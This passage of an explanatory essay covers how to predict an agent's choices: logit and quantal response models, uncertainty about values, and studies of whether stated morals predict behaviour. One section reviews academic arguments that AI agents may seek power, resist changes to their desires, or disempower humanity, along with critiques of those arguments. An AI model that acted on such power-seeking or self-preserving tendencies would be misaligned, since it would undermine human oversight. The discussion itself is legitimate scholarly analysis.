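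The best model varied from person to person. Among 106 people who used the coin at least once, the model based on close values was best for 29, the one based on two deserving patients for 22, and plain logit for 5. But the improvement over logit was small for the typical person. For people without the coin option, models based on the difference in value gave the choices they made an average probability of about 0.63, compared with 0.58 for logit.

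Scale may explain some of that advantage. The difference-based models score each patient by the full difference in value between the two patients, which doubles the gap between their scores, and the researchers limited the size of the weights. If plain logit had the same limits, it could reach only half the effective precision. Two other indecision models, which scored each patient by that patient's own value, did no better than logit on forced choices, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

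For Mara, the predictor can add postponement as a third option. If she values it at 12 and her precision is 0.5, the probability that she chooses the campaign falls from 0.92 to 0.77, the health programme's probability falls to 0.06, and the probability that she postpones is 0.17. The predictor should estimate the value of postponement from how often she has postponed similar decisions, and adjust it according to why she postpones. If close calls make her hesitate, the value should be higher when the gap between the grants is smaller. If she hates turning down good projects, it should be higher when both applications are strong.

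### When the outcome depends on someone else's choice

Mara's evaluations may depend on what another agent does. Suppose a second foundation has the same values, beliefs and options, and both must decide on the same day without consulting each other. If both fund the campaign, Mara's grant raises the campaign's chance of success by only 0.3 instead of 0.5, so the grant is worth 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9 to her. Her evaluations are as follows.

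| | The other foundation funds the health programme | The other foundation funds the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Mara funds the health programme | 10 | 10 |
| Mara funds the campaign | 15 | 9 |

If the other foundation funds the campaign with probability q, Mara evaluates the campaign at 15 − 6q. A predictor who ignored the other foundation would give her a 0.92 chance of funding it. But if she expects the other foundation to fund it with probability 0.92, her evaluation falls to about 9.5 and her probability of funding it falls to 0.43. If the other foundation expects her to fund it with probability 0.43, its own probability of funding it rises to 0.77, and so on.

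McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, resolve this by looking for the point at which the expectations and the probabilities agree. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses with some noise according to the expected value of its options, and expects the others to do the same. With logit noise and a precision of 0.5, the two foundations' shared probability must satisfy

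q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.5(5 − 6q)))

The solution is about 0.64, well below the 0.92 for Mara on her own.

McKelvey and Palfrey show that as the noise shrinks to zero, these solutions approach Nash equilibria, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one foundation funds the campaign and the other funds health. In the third, each chooses at random, funding the campaign with probability 5/6. There is more than one solution even with a moderate amount of noise. At a precision of 1, each foundation might fund the campaign with probability 0.70, or one might do so with probability 0.95 and the other with 0.33. The numbers don't determine which foundation would have the higher probability, so the predictor would need other information, such as which one usually supports animal causes.

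McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to data from various experiments. A good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that the general model can match any pattern of behaviour in any game of this kind, even under strong restrictions on the noise. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* replies that the model restricts behaviour strongly if the players' responses satisfy four intuitive axioms of random choice. A logit version makes a definite prediction that could be wrong if its precision is estimated from Mara's other decisions, but it is much less informative if the precision is chosen to fit the game itself.

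Equilibrium also assumes that each foundation knows the other's values and correctly predicts its behaviour. If Mara has never heard of the other foundation, the forecast should stay at 0.92. If she learns the other foundation's decision before making her own, ordinary logit gives 0.38 when it has funded the campaign and 0.92 when it hasn't. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) covers games played in turns, where the foundation that goes first must anticipate the other's response.

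### Choosing a model

The right choice model depends on the menu and on how much the predictor knows about the agent's past choices.

| Situation | Model | What the predictor needs besides evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, or several that differ in unrelated ways | Logit | A precision |
| Several options that divide into clear groups | Nested logit | The groups and a precision for each |
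| Several options with overlapping similarities | Probit with correlated noise | Choices from many different menus |
| The agent can postpone or refuse | Logit with indecision as an option | How often the agent has postponed, and why |
| Others decide at the same time and affect the outcome | Quantal response equilibrium | The others' values, precision and expectations |

With a long enough record of choices, a predictor could use a more flexible statistical model that doesn't assume any of these forms. Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, simulated people who followed five different choice rules, then compared how well four models learned the rules from their choices. Under one rule, a person compares the options only on the most important feature, unless they barely differ on it. Someone who means "humans first" literally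 would choose this way. The more flexible models generally predicted better than logistic regression. In one experiment, each model had between 10 and 100 choices to learn from.

That is encouraging, but real people don't follow one known rule throughout. In the kidney experiment, a neural network trained on 20 answers per person predicted best for more people than any other model did. But among people who had the option to flip a coin, its typical performance was slightly worse than random guessing, because it had fitted quirks in its training answers. With a record as short as Mara's 20 grants, logit is the safer choice.

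## When the predictor is unsure what the agent values

At a precision of 0.5, the forecast that Mara funds the campaign is 0.92 if 0.7 and 0.3 are her own credences in T1 and T2. Suppose instead that she has already decided whether animals count, but the predictor doesn't know what she decided. It has only a survey of grant officers, in which 70% were certain that only humans count and 30% were certain that animals count too. The probabilities and the value of each grant on each view are unchanged, but the forecast falls to 0.30.

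### Averaging before or after the choice model

If Mara is the one who is unsure, her doubt affects how she evaluates the grants, so the averaging comes first. Grant B is worth 10 less than Grant A on T1 and 40 more on T2. The average gap in Grant B's favor is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 40 = 5, which gives 0.92 as before.

If only the predictor is unsure, Mara acts on one theory rather than averaging the two. If she is certain of T1, the gap is −10 and the probability that she funds the campaign is 1 ÷ (1 + e^5), or about 0.007. If she is certain of T2, the gap is 40 and the probability is practically 1. The predictor doesn't know which theory she holds, so the forecast is the weighted average of the two probabilities, 0.7 × 0.007 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

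Write F(z) for 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), and d1 and d2 for the gaps on T1 and T2. The two forecasts are then

Agent's doubt: F(β(0.7 × d1 + 0.3 × d2))

Predictor's doubt: 0.7 × F(β × d1) + 0.3 × F(β × d2)

The two forecasts differ because a probability can't exceed 1. If a successful campaign were worth a million on T2, the first forecast would rise to almost 1, since the stakes on T2 would dominate Mara's average. The second would stay at 0.30, because if Mara is certain of T2, she was already sure to fund the campaign. The hypothesis that an agent is certain of a view can add at most its own probability to the forecast, so fanaticism is a problem only when the agent is the one who is unsure.

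The difference also depends on how consistent Mara is.

| Precision β | Mara is unsure and averages | Mara is certain and the predictor is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

At a precision of 0.01, her choices are nearly random, so it hardly matters whether the doubt is hers or the predictor's. At 0.5, the predictor should expect her to choose a different grant depending on whose doubt it is.

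What Mara says will often show which formula applies. "I'm 70% sure that only humans count" describes her own doubt, while a colleague's "she's probably one of the humans-only people" describes the colleague's. Questions about stakes also help. If she is certain of T1, she will refuse the campaign however much good it would do for animals. If she is unsure and averages, she will switch to it once a success is worth more than about 67. (Someone who is unsure but follows the most credible view would also refuse, so a refusal doesn't prove certainty.)

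A predictor who can't tell which case applies should average the two forecasts, weighting each by its probability. If the cases are equally likely, the result is 0.61. The same method handles doubt about her weighing rule. If the predictor gives a 0.6 chance that she averages over her views and a 0.4 chance that she follows the most credible one, the forecast is 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.55.

### A study that uses both formulas

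Martinho and colleagues use one formula to estimate people's values and the other to design an AI system. Their data come from an experiment in which participants supported or opposed versions of a large national transport investment scheme. Each version would raise or lower each of four things from present levels: vehicle ownership tax, travel time, non-fatal traffic injuries and traffic deaths. There are 16 possible versions.

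They fitted a latent-class model, which assumes that the population consists of a few groups with different values but doesn't require anyone to know who belongs to which group. They estimated the model by finding the class sizes and values that best explain the participants' answers. To predict whether a random participant will support a scheme, the analyst calculates the probability of support in each class and averages these probabilities, weighted by class size. A predictor who is unsure what an agent values uses the same formula.

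The table shows the three classes. Each weight is the utility a scheme loses by raising that item above its present level, or gains by lowering it. The shares follow from the published utilities.

| Class | Share | Tax | Travel time | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 2.56 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 64.6% | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.92 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 21.5% | 1.02 | 1.72 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

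Class 1 cares mainly about tax, Class 2 about safety and Class 3 about travel time.

Martinho and colleagues compare two imaginary AI systems that choose policies. The morally certain system uses a single set of weights, estimated as if everyone belonged to one class. The morally uncertain system treats each class as a moral view and the class's share of the population as the credence in that view. It then averages each policy's three utilities, one from each class, weighted by these credences. The same formula is used for an agent's own moral uncertainty.

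Correcting an apparent sign error in the published utilities makes both systems rank all 16 schemes in the same order, so the corrected figures contain no case in which moral uncertainty changes which of two schemes a system prefers. The apparent error is in the certain system's utility for a scheme that would cut tax and deaths but lengthen journeys and increase injuries. The published value is −1.07, but the weights for the single class give +1.07. The uncertain system gives this scheme 1.41 and, if the published value is left uncorrected, prefers it to six schemes that the certain system ranks above it.

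The systems agree because the single set of weights is roughly proportional to the average of the three classes' weights, with each weight 13% to 26% smaller. Some shrinkage is expected, because a model that assumes everyone has the same values has to treat their disagreements as inconsistency.

### Population shares are not credences

Treating the class shares as credences is harder to defend for prediction. Suppose a scheme would cut tax and travel time but cause more injuries and deaths. If the model's constant labelled "oppose" is the value of opposing a scheme, the three classes would support this one with probabilities of 0.92, 0.03 and 0.60. Weighting these probabilities by the class shares gives 0.27, which is the right forecast for a participant picked at random. Averaging the classes' utilities first gives 0.13, because the largest class objects strongly and pulls down the average.

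The 0.13 would be right for a single person torn between the three outlooks in those proportions. But the shares don't show that any such person exists, because participants who were all completely certain of their values could produce the same results.

The mistake can be hard to notice. For a scheme that would raise tax but improve everything else, averaging the probabilities gives 0.66 and averaging the utilities gives 0.67. An analyst who checked only this scheme might conclude that the order of averaging doesn't matter.

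The averaged utilities also depend on comparing how much different people care, which the data can't support. As with Mara's past choices, the model can't separate how much people care from how consistently they answer. Suppose a scheme would cut tax and injuries but lengthen journeys and increase deaths. Supporting it has an average utility 0.21 lower than opposing it, so the uncertain system would oppose it. But if members of Class 1 had answered half as consistently as everyone else, their real values would be twice as large as estimated. Supporting the scheme would then have an average utility 0.15 higher than opposing it, and the system would support it.

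The formula still applies to the AI system itself if its designers program it to use population shares as credences. A predictor should then average the utilities using those shares as weights to forecast the system's decisions. To forecast a citizen's vote on the same scheme, the predictor should average the probabilities instead.

### Why an average belief misleads

The same distinction applies to beliefs about facts. Suppose Mara still splits her credence 0.7/0.3 between the two views and averages over them, but the predictor doesn't know whether she gives the campaign a 0.5 or a 0.2 chance of working, and thinks the two equally likely. The predictor should not use the average, 0.35, which would give Grant B a score of 0.3 × 0.35 × 100 = 10.5, a gap of 0.5, and a forecast of 0.56.

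But Mara doesn't believe 0.35 under either hypothesis. If she believes 0.5, she funds the campaign with the usual probability of 0.92. If she believes 0.2, Grant B scores 6 and the probability is 0.12. The correct forecast is the average of these two probabilities, 0.52.

An error of 0.04 is small, but it grows as Mara becomes more consistent. At a precision of 1, the correct forecast is 0.51, while using the average belief gives 0.62. If she never makes mistakes, the correct forecast is 0.5, since she is equally likely to hold either belief, but using the average belief would predict that she is certain to fund the campaign.

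Using the average belief would be right if Mara herself were the one who was unsure. If she had read two equally credible reports, one putting the chance of success at 0.5 and the other at 0.2, she could reasonably settle on 0.35, and the forecast would be 0.56.

### Values known only in outline

A predictor often has a range of possible credences instead of two or three definite hypotheses. Suppose Mara says only that animals might count but probably don't. The predictor takes this to mean that her credence in T2 is between 0 and 0.5, and considers every value in that range equally likely.

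Grant B's score is 50 times her credence, so it beats Grant A's score of 10 if her credence is above 0.2. If she averages and makes no mistakes, she funds the campaign for any credence between 0.2 and 0.5, which is three fifths of the range, so the forecast is 0.6. Allowing for mistakes at a precision of 0.5 barely changes the forecast, because her errors on either side of the threshold nearly cancel out. Using only the midpoint of the range, 0.25, would give a forecast of 0.78 at the same precision, which is much too confident.

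The predictor may also be uncertain how much the agent values a success. If the predictor knows her credence is 0.3 but thinks she values a success at anything from 60 to 120, the threshold is about 67. The forecast is 0.89 if she makes no mistakes and 0.79 at a precision of 0.5. Mistakes matter more here because many of the possible values are close to the threshold and most of them are on the same side of it.

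Mara funds the campaign when her credence is above 20 divided by the value of a success. If both numbers are uncertain and independent, averaging over their ranges gives a probability of 1 − 40 × (ln 2 ÷ 60), or about 0.54, that she funds it. (The logarithm comes from averaging 1 ÷ v over values of v from 60 to 120.) With more complicated uncertainty, the predictor can draw several thousand possible versions of Mara at random, calculate each one's probability of choosing the campaign, and average the results.

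These forecasts depend heavily on the ranges. If the predictor had taken "probably don't" to mean a credence between 0 and 0.3, the forecast of 0.6 would have fallen to 0.33. The predictor also assumed that every credence in the range was equally likely, which Mara didn't say. Before using a range like this, a predictor should check how the forecast changes under other reasonable readings of her words.

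### When the agent's desires are almost unknown

In the extreme case, the predictor knows almost nothing about what the agent wants. Philosophers have studied this case with future AI systems in mind. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares it to predicting a chess computer. Nobody could predict Deep Blue's exact moves without playing as well as Deep Blue, but people could be confident that it would win. Similarly, a predictor may be able to tell what kinds of things an agent will do without knowing its goals.

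The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue things such as survival and resources, because these are useful for a wide range of goals. If this instrumental convergence thesis is true, a predictor could forecast some behaviour of an AI system whose values nobody knows.

A predictor should be wary of the thesis's inference from what would be useful to what an agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Pursuing something useful can also mean giving up other things the agent values. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire might help him, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values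 the time it would take more than the money.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow asks what follows if we know nothing about the desires of an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia. Her desires assign a number to each possible world, meaning each complete way things could turn out. She chooses the option with the highest expected value according to those numbers.

He represents ignorance of Sia's desires with three assumptions. First, we expect every world to satisfy her equally well. Second, her satisfaction with a world is as likely to be above that expected level by a given amount as below it by the same amount. Third, learning how much she likes some worlds gives us no information about how much she likes the others. He also assumes that a world includes what Sia chose, so she can care about her own actions as well as their results.

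With two options, these assumptions give a forecast of 0.5. The difference between the options' expected values is a weighted sum of independent quantities, each symmetric about the same average, so it is symmetric about zero and equally likely to favour either option. A predictor who knew this little about Mara would give each grant a probability of 0.5, however likely the campaign was to work.

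With three or more options, Sia is more likely to choose ones that leave less to chance, if we also assume that her satisfaction with each world follows the same normal distribution. The expected value of an option with several possible results is an average, so it tends to be close to the middle. An option with only one possible result is more likely to be very good or very bad by her standards, and therefore more likely to be the best. The effect is small. If one option has only one possible result and two others each have two equally likely results, she chooses them with probabilities of about 37%, 32% and 32%, compared with 33% each without this bias. Gallow also proves that, even without assuming normal distributions, the probability that she chooses each option is at least 25% when there are three options and 12.5% when there are four.

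He finds two more biases in decisions with several stages. One is towards choices that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days and can take only one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 90% chance that she will turn down the first.

The other bias is towards keeping her current desires. In Gallow's example, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two outcomes, or change them, which would lead her to pick the first outcome. If she keeps them, she gets whichever of two results she now prefers, while changing them leaves only one possible result. If her satisfaction with each of the three results follows the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. Gallow has since clarified that this is a bias against having her desires changed, not a bias towards survival. If she died, her desires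 would end without being changed.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. Wanting more choices can even put survival at risk. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Most of her possible plans begin with Russian roulette, so she is more likely to start by playing it than by taking the safe option. Gallow concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support Bostrom's view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

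### Tarsney's account of power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a more mixed conclusion. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected value, but he assumes less about its desires. He drops Gallow's assumption that learning how much the agent values one outcome tells us nothing about how much it values the others. He does assume that swapping the values of any outcomes doesn't change how likely a set of desires is, that no set of desires is ruled out in advance, and that there is zero probability that the agent values all outcomes equally.

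He defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including gambles over several outcomes. If one situation allows every result that another does and more, an agent with random desires is more likely than not to choose it. If that situation extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

These results give some support to Bostrom's examples. By doing nothing, an agent that survives can usually get whatever would have happened after its death, so survival gives it at least as wide a range of possible outcomes. Free information can't narrow the range, because the agent can ignore it. Money and computing power widen the range if they help with every goal, though Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation.

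Tarsney's results are more favourable to power partly because he doesn't build the agent's choice into the outcome. Suppose Mara can commit her money to project X today, or wait a month and then choose between X and Y. Each project's result is certain, waiting costs nothing, and the predictor knows nothing about her values. On Tarsney's account, she is equally likely to prefer either project, leaving aside exact ties. She waits if she prefers Y, but if she prefers X she is indifferent about waiting and picks at random. The probability that she waits is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. On Gallow's account, funding X today and funding X in a month are different worlds, and she might prefer either. She waits unless funding X today is the best of the three possibilities, so the probability is 2/3 if her satisfaction with each follows the same distribution.

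Both accounts predict that she will probably wait, but the example is unusually favourable because waiting offers everything that committing today does. If waiting had a fee, this would no longer be true, and Tarsney's result wouldn't apply. He acknowledges that most real choices involve trade-offs like this.

He therefore looks for a looser definition of power that depends only on how much control an agent has over outcomes, not on which outcomes it can bring about. For example, being able to choose between two outcomes would count as more power than facing a coin toss between two others. An agent with random desires is more likely than not to prefer the choice, though it may like both coin-toss outcomes better than either outcome it could choose.

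Even this can't rank every pair of situations. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out one outcome and get one of the other three at random. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

| Agent | Value of ruling out one outcome | Value of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
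| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance at the one good outcome. A predictor who doesn't know which kind they are dealing with can't say which situation the agent would choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power avoids this problem.

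He thinks power is a better guide when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be very valuable to most agents, unless their alternatives were already very good or seeking power had very large downsides. In a world with many powerful agents, where nobody can hope for that much control, power may be relatively little help in predicting what agents do.

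### Objections to predicting from ignorance

Gallow warns that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. If power means being able to achieve your goals without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so is anything else you can get without giving anything up. Tarsney's definition doesn't depend on the agent's own goals, and he replies that his results also show that an agent may give something up or take risks to gain power. This answers the triviality objection, but it doesn't address the worry that the conditions for his results are rarely met.

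An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself. Tarsney accepts that no goal would then be almost certain to attract every agent. But he argues that if we know nothing about an agent's desires, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still choose power more often than not. This is plausible when we know that little about an agent, but a predictor who knew that the agent's designers had tried to make it averse to seeking power would have good reason to treat the two possibilities differently.

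Other formal results need stronger assumptions. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. A reward function specifies what an agent gets for reaching each state of its environment. Tarsney objects that such theorems rest on fairly specific assumptions about the agent's goals and the decisions it faces, so they give only limited support to a general claim about seeking power.

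Thorstad argues that even a proof that agents will probably seek some power would not show that they will seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank and very few want to rule the world. Anyone forecasting catastrophe therefore has to say how much power the agent would seek and what it would sacrifice to get it. Tarsney leaves most questions of this kind open. He says working out the probabilities would require precise assumptions about how the agent's desires arise.

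A predictor has some information about what a real AI system values, because developers train these systems for particular purposes. Gallow suggests that an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the other desires it could have. But training is an imperfect guide to what an agent wants. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He argues that mistakes like this become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments, and that no known example comes close to a failure that would lead an agent to disempower humanity.

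To support this, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it answered no and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can recognise and state sensible values, but weak evidence about what it would do if it had the power and opportunity.

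## How well stated values predict what people do

The forecasts for Mara assume a close link between her stated values and her actions. At a precision of 0.5, they give the campaign a probability of 0.92. Researchers have measured this link in real people, using statements that range from general moral principles to specific intentions. General values usually predict behaviour poorly. More specific statements tend to predict it better, but many people still fail to do what they sincerely intend.

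### What a correlation means for a single forecast

Researchers often report the strength of the link between stated values and behaviour as a correlation. If questionnaire scores have a correlation of 0 with some behaviour, people who score higher don't tend to do it more or less. A correlation of 1 would allow perfect prediction. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that the scores account for, so with a correlation of 0.2 they account for 4%.

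To turn a correlation into a probability, suppose that many grant officers face Mara's choice and half of them fund the campaign. Mara's score for concern about animals is one standard deviation above their average, which is higher than about 84% of them. Suppose also that the scores and the officers' inclination to fund the campaign both follow normal distributions. If the correlation is r, officers with Mara's score have an average inclination r standard deviations above the average for all officers, and they vary around it with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). An officer funds the campaign if their inclination is above the overall average, so the probability for Mara is

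Φ(r ÷ √(1 − r²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its average. If only one officer in ten funds the campaign, the inclination has to be at least 1.28 standard deviations above average, which gives the last column of the table.

| Correlation | Share of variation | P(campaign) if half of officers fund it | P(campaign) if one in ten funds it |
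|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.91 | 0.21 |

A correlation of 0.2 raises the forecast only from 0.50 to 0.58. When the action is rare, even a correlation of 0.8 leaves Mara unlikely to take it. A predictor should therefore find out how often people in her position fund such campaigns before adjusting for what she says about animals.

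### General moral values

Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, compared people's answers to moral questionnaires with their everyday conduct in three Dutch samples. In the first, 2,320 members of a national survey panel answered six questions about care and fairness from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They also reported whether they volunteered for humanitarian, environmental, religious or similar organisations, and how many hours a week they spent caring informally for someone. Their moral scores were not significantly related to volunteering or to hours of informal care.

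Even if the estimated effect on volunteering were real, it would be small. About 8% of the sample volunteered, and a score ten points higher on the 6-to-36 scale would raise a typical member's chance of volunteering to about 10%.

The second sample was 1,396 people who reported in May 2020 how well they had followed the Dutch government's Covid-19 rules. They also rated their agreement with statements about group loyalty, reciprocity, deference and fairness. The strongest link was between valuing fairness and keeping a distance from others, with a standardised coefficient of 0.15, compared with 0.26 for age. (A standardised coefficient is similar to a correlation, but it adjusts for the other variables, which here were the other values, age, gender and education.) Age, gender and education together accounted for 8.2% of the variation in distancing, and adding all four values raised this to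 only 10.9%.

Students recruited the sample, and two thirds of its members were under 25, so it was far from representative. Each value score came from only three questions, whose answers didn't agree very closely, and imprecise measurement makes correlations look weaker than they are. The standard correction would raise the correlation of 0.15 to roughly 0.25, which is still too low to predict one person's actions with confidence.

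Participants in all three samples reported their own behaviour, which probably makes the link between values and behaviour look stronger than it is, because someone who wants to appear caring can exaggerate both their values and their good deeds. Van den Berg and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies of moral values and specific kinds of behaviour, and found that the significant correlations were no higher than 0.2 to 0.3. Even those may be too high, because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published.

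The link is weak partly because a general value often doesn't favour a particular action. Van den Berg and colleagues describe two people who both value care and are driving their mothers to hospital in an emergency. One speeds to get there sooner, and the other keeps to the limit to avoid hurting anyone. Priorities among values can also change with the situation. A civil servant who ranks fairness above loyalty may refuse to speed up a friend's permit, but would not toss a coin to decide whether to save that friend or a stranger from drowning.

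### Values about the subject of the choice

If general values are too vague, questions about the subject of the choice should predict better. This was tested with food in the third Dutch sample, where 2,379 panel members answered the six general questions about care and fairness and six about animals, such as whether society has a moral obligation to promote animal welfare. They also reported how often they ate chicken and meat substitutes.

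The general score had a coefficient of 0.07 for eating meat substitutes, compared with 0.23 for the animal score. The general score no longer had a significant effect once the analysis included the animal score. For the number of days people ate chicken, the general score had no detectable effect, and the animal score had a coefficient of only −0.07.

A predictor should therefore ask Mara about animals instead of about care in general, but shouldn't treat her answer as conclusive. The 0.23 may also overstate how well values predict later behaviour, because the panel members reported their diets in October 2012 and their values in November. People who already ate meat substitutes may have come to care more about animals, or may have described their values to fit their diet.

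### People who study ethics for a living

Ordinary people's stated values might predict their behavior badly because they have never thought those values through. Ethics professors are a good test of this because they spend their careers thinking about moral questions. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 of them, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. The survey covered joining academic societies, voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, vegetarianism, organ and blood donation, answering students' emails, giving to charity and responding honestly to surveys.

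According to an earlier draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), ethicists didn't behave significantly better than the two comparison groups on any issue. But prediction depends more on whether people who express stricter views also act more strictly, which can be true even in a group that behaves no better than others on average. The results on this were mixed. Ethicists showed the strongest relationship between attitudes and behaviour for voting, but the weakest for charitable donations.

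The emails are especially informative because the researchers measured the behaviour directly. Rust (2013) reports that professors' views about answering emails correlated with how often they thought they answered them, particularly among ethicists. But their views did not correlate significantly with how often they actually answered in any of the three groups, and their estimates were at best weakly related to their actual response rates. Researchers who relied on those estimates would have concluded that professors act on their values. The links in the Dutch samples, where nobody checked what participants did, could be inflated in the same way.

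Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the research with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* quotes their conclusion that ethicists held stronger normative attitudes but did not differ in their moral behaviour or in how consistently they acted on their attitudes. Samples of this size could have missed small differences. Still, a predictor has no good reason to trust Mara's statements more just because she has read a lot of moral philosophy.

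### Hypothetical dilemmas and real ones

A hypothetical choice is more specific than a statement of values because it describes the options and their consequences. The best-known examples in moral psychology are trolley problems, which ask whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several others. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) tested whether people's answers predict a real choice of this kind.

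Students first rated how acceptable it was to sacrifice someone in ten hypothetical dilemmas. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory with an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other one mouse. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, and the experimenters told the students this immediately afterwards. Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas but only read a description of the mouse experiment and said what they would do.

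In the real version of the experiment, 84% of students pressed the button to spare five mice a shock, compared with 66% in the hypothetical version. A predictor who took the hypothetical answers at face value would therefore have underestimated how likely students were to press it by 18 percentage points.

Students' answers to the ten dilemmas also did little to predict who would press the button in the real experiment. Among students who only imagined the experiment, rating sacrifice one point more acceptable on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14, enough to raise a probability of 0.66 to 0.81. In the real experiment, it multiplied the odds by 1.35, which would raise a probability of 0.84 to 0.88, and the effect was not statistically significant. Students who found sacrifice more acceptable did have fewer doubts about their decision and felt less uncomfortable.

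Bostyn (2019) answers several criticisms of the experiment in a reply written with Arne Roets. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in another don't establish a difference between the groups, and when they tested the difference itself, it wasn't significant. Bostyn and Roets accept this, but say the test had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. The real experiment had a 97% chance of detecting an effect as strong as the one in the hypothetical group, so a link of that strength is unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a weaker one.

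Two other features of the experiment limit what a predictor can learn from it. First, the students were on average 55% certain that the machine wouldn't deliver any shocks, so many may have treated the choice as only partly real. Accounting for their scepticism didn't change the results, though. Second, nobody answered the hypothetical question about the mice before facing the real choice. The experiment tested whether opinions about sacrificing people predict what someone does to mice, which is a weaker test of stated values than asking the same person about the same choice.

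A later experiment replaced the mice with people. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 participants could let two people receive a painful electric shock or redirect it to a third person. The shocks were real, though the recipients were working with the researchers. Participants' answers to traditional dilemmas "moderately predict" their real choices. Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, describes the connection as "only very modest". Both descriptions imply that the link is real but too weak for confident forecasts about individuals.

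Each participant made the choice again after watching the first shock. About a third changed their decision, mostly to share the pain more evenly, and Bostyn says that the first decision did not predict the second. These results are compatible. If about four in five participants pick one particular option in each round, two unrelated choices by the same person will differ about a third of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). Mara could likewise change her choice from one grant to the next if she cares about the overall balance of her grants.

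### Old answers and small sums

People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas can help predict their choices years later. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley problems online four or five years earlier. This time, the trolley threatened other participants' $1 bonuses, but never the decision-maker's own. Participants decided whether to divert it in 15 scenarios with different numbers of bonuses on each track, knowing that the researcher would carry out their decision in one randomly selected scenario.

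People who had consistently chosen the least harmful option in the hypothetical problems were more likely to do so again with real money. Those who hadn't diverted the trolley when doing so would have reduced the harm were also more likely to repeat that choice. There was weaker evidence that people who had diverted it when this didn't reduce the harm were more likely to do the same again.

A significant predictor isn't always useful. In the scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, about 87% of participants always destroyed as few bonuses as possible. Someone who predicted this for everyone, without knowing their earlier answers, would have been right for that same 87%. Stated values can improve predictions the most when people behave differently from one another, as grant officers might in Mara's case.

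Hypothetical answers can also err in either direction. In a 2012 study by FeldmanHall and colleagues, cited by Bostyn et al., people were more willing to harm others for money in reality than in a hypothetical version of the same choice. In the mouse experiment, by contrast, students facing the real choice were more willing to act to reduce the total harm. A predictor therefore can't correct hypothetical answers by assuming that people are always worse than they claim. Where personal gain is involved, the excuse effect described earlier is a reason to expect more selfishness.

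### Intentions to do one thing

An intention is closer to action than a value or a moral judgment. Van den Berg and colleagues use a four-stage model in which a person notices that a value is relevant, judges what it requires, forms an intention and carries it out. If each stage succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, a value would lead to action 41% of the time, while an intention, with only the last stage left, would do so 80% of the time.

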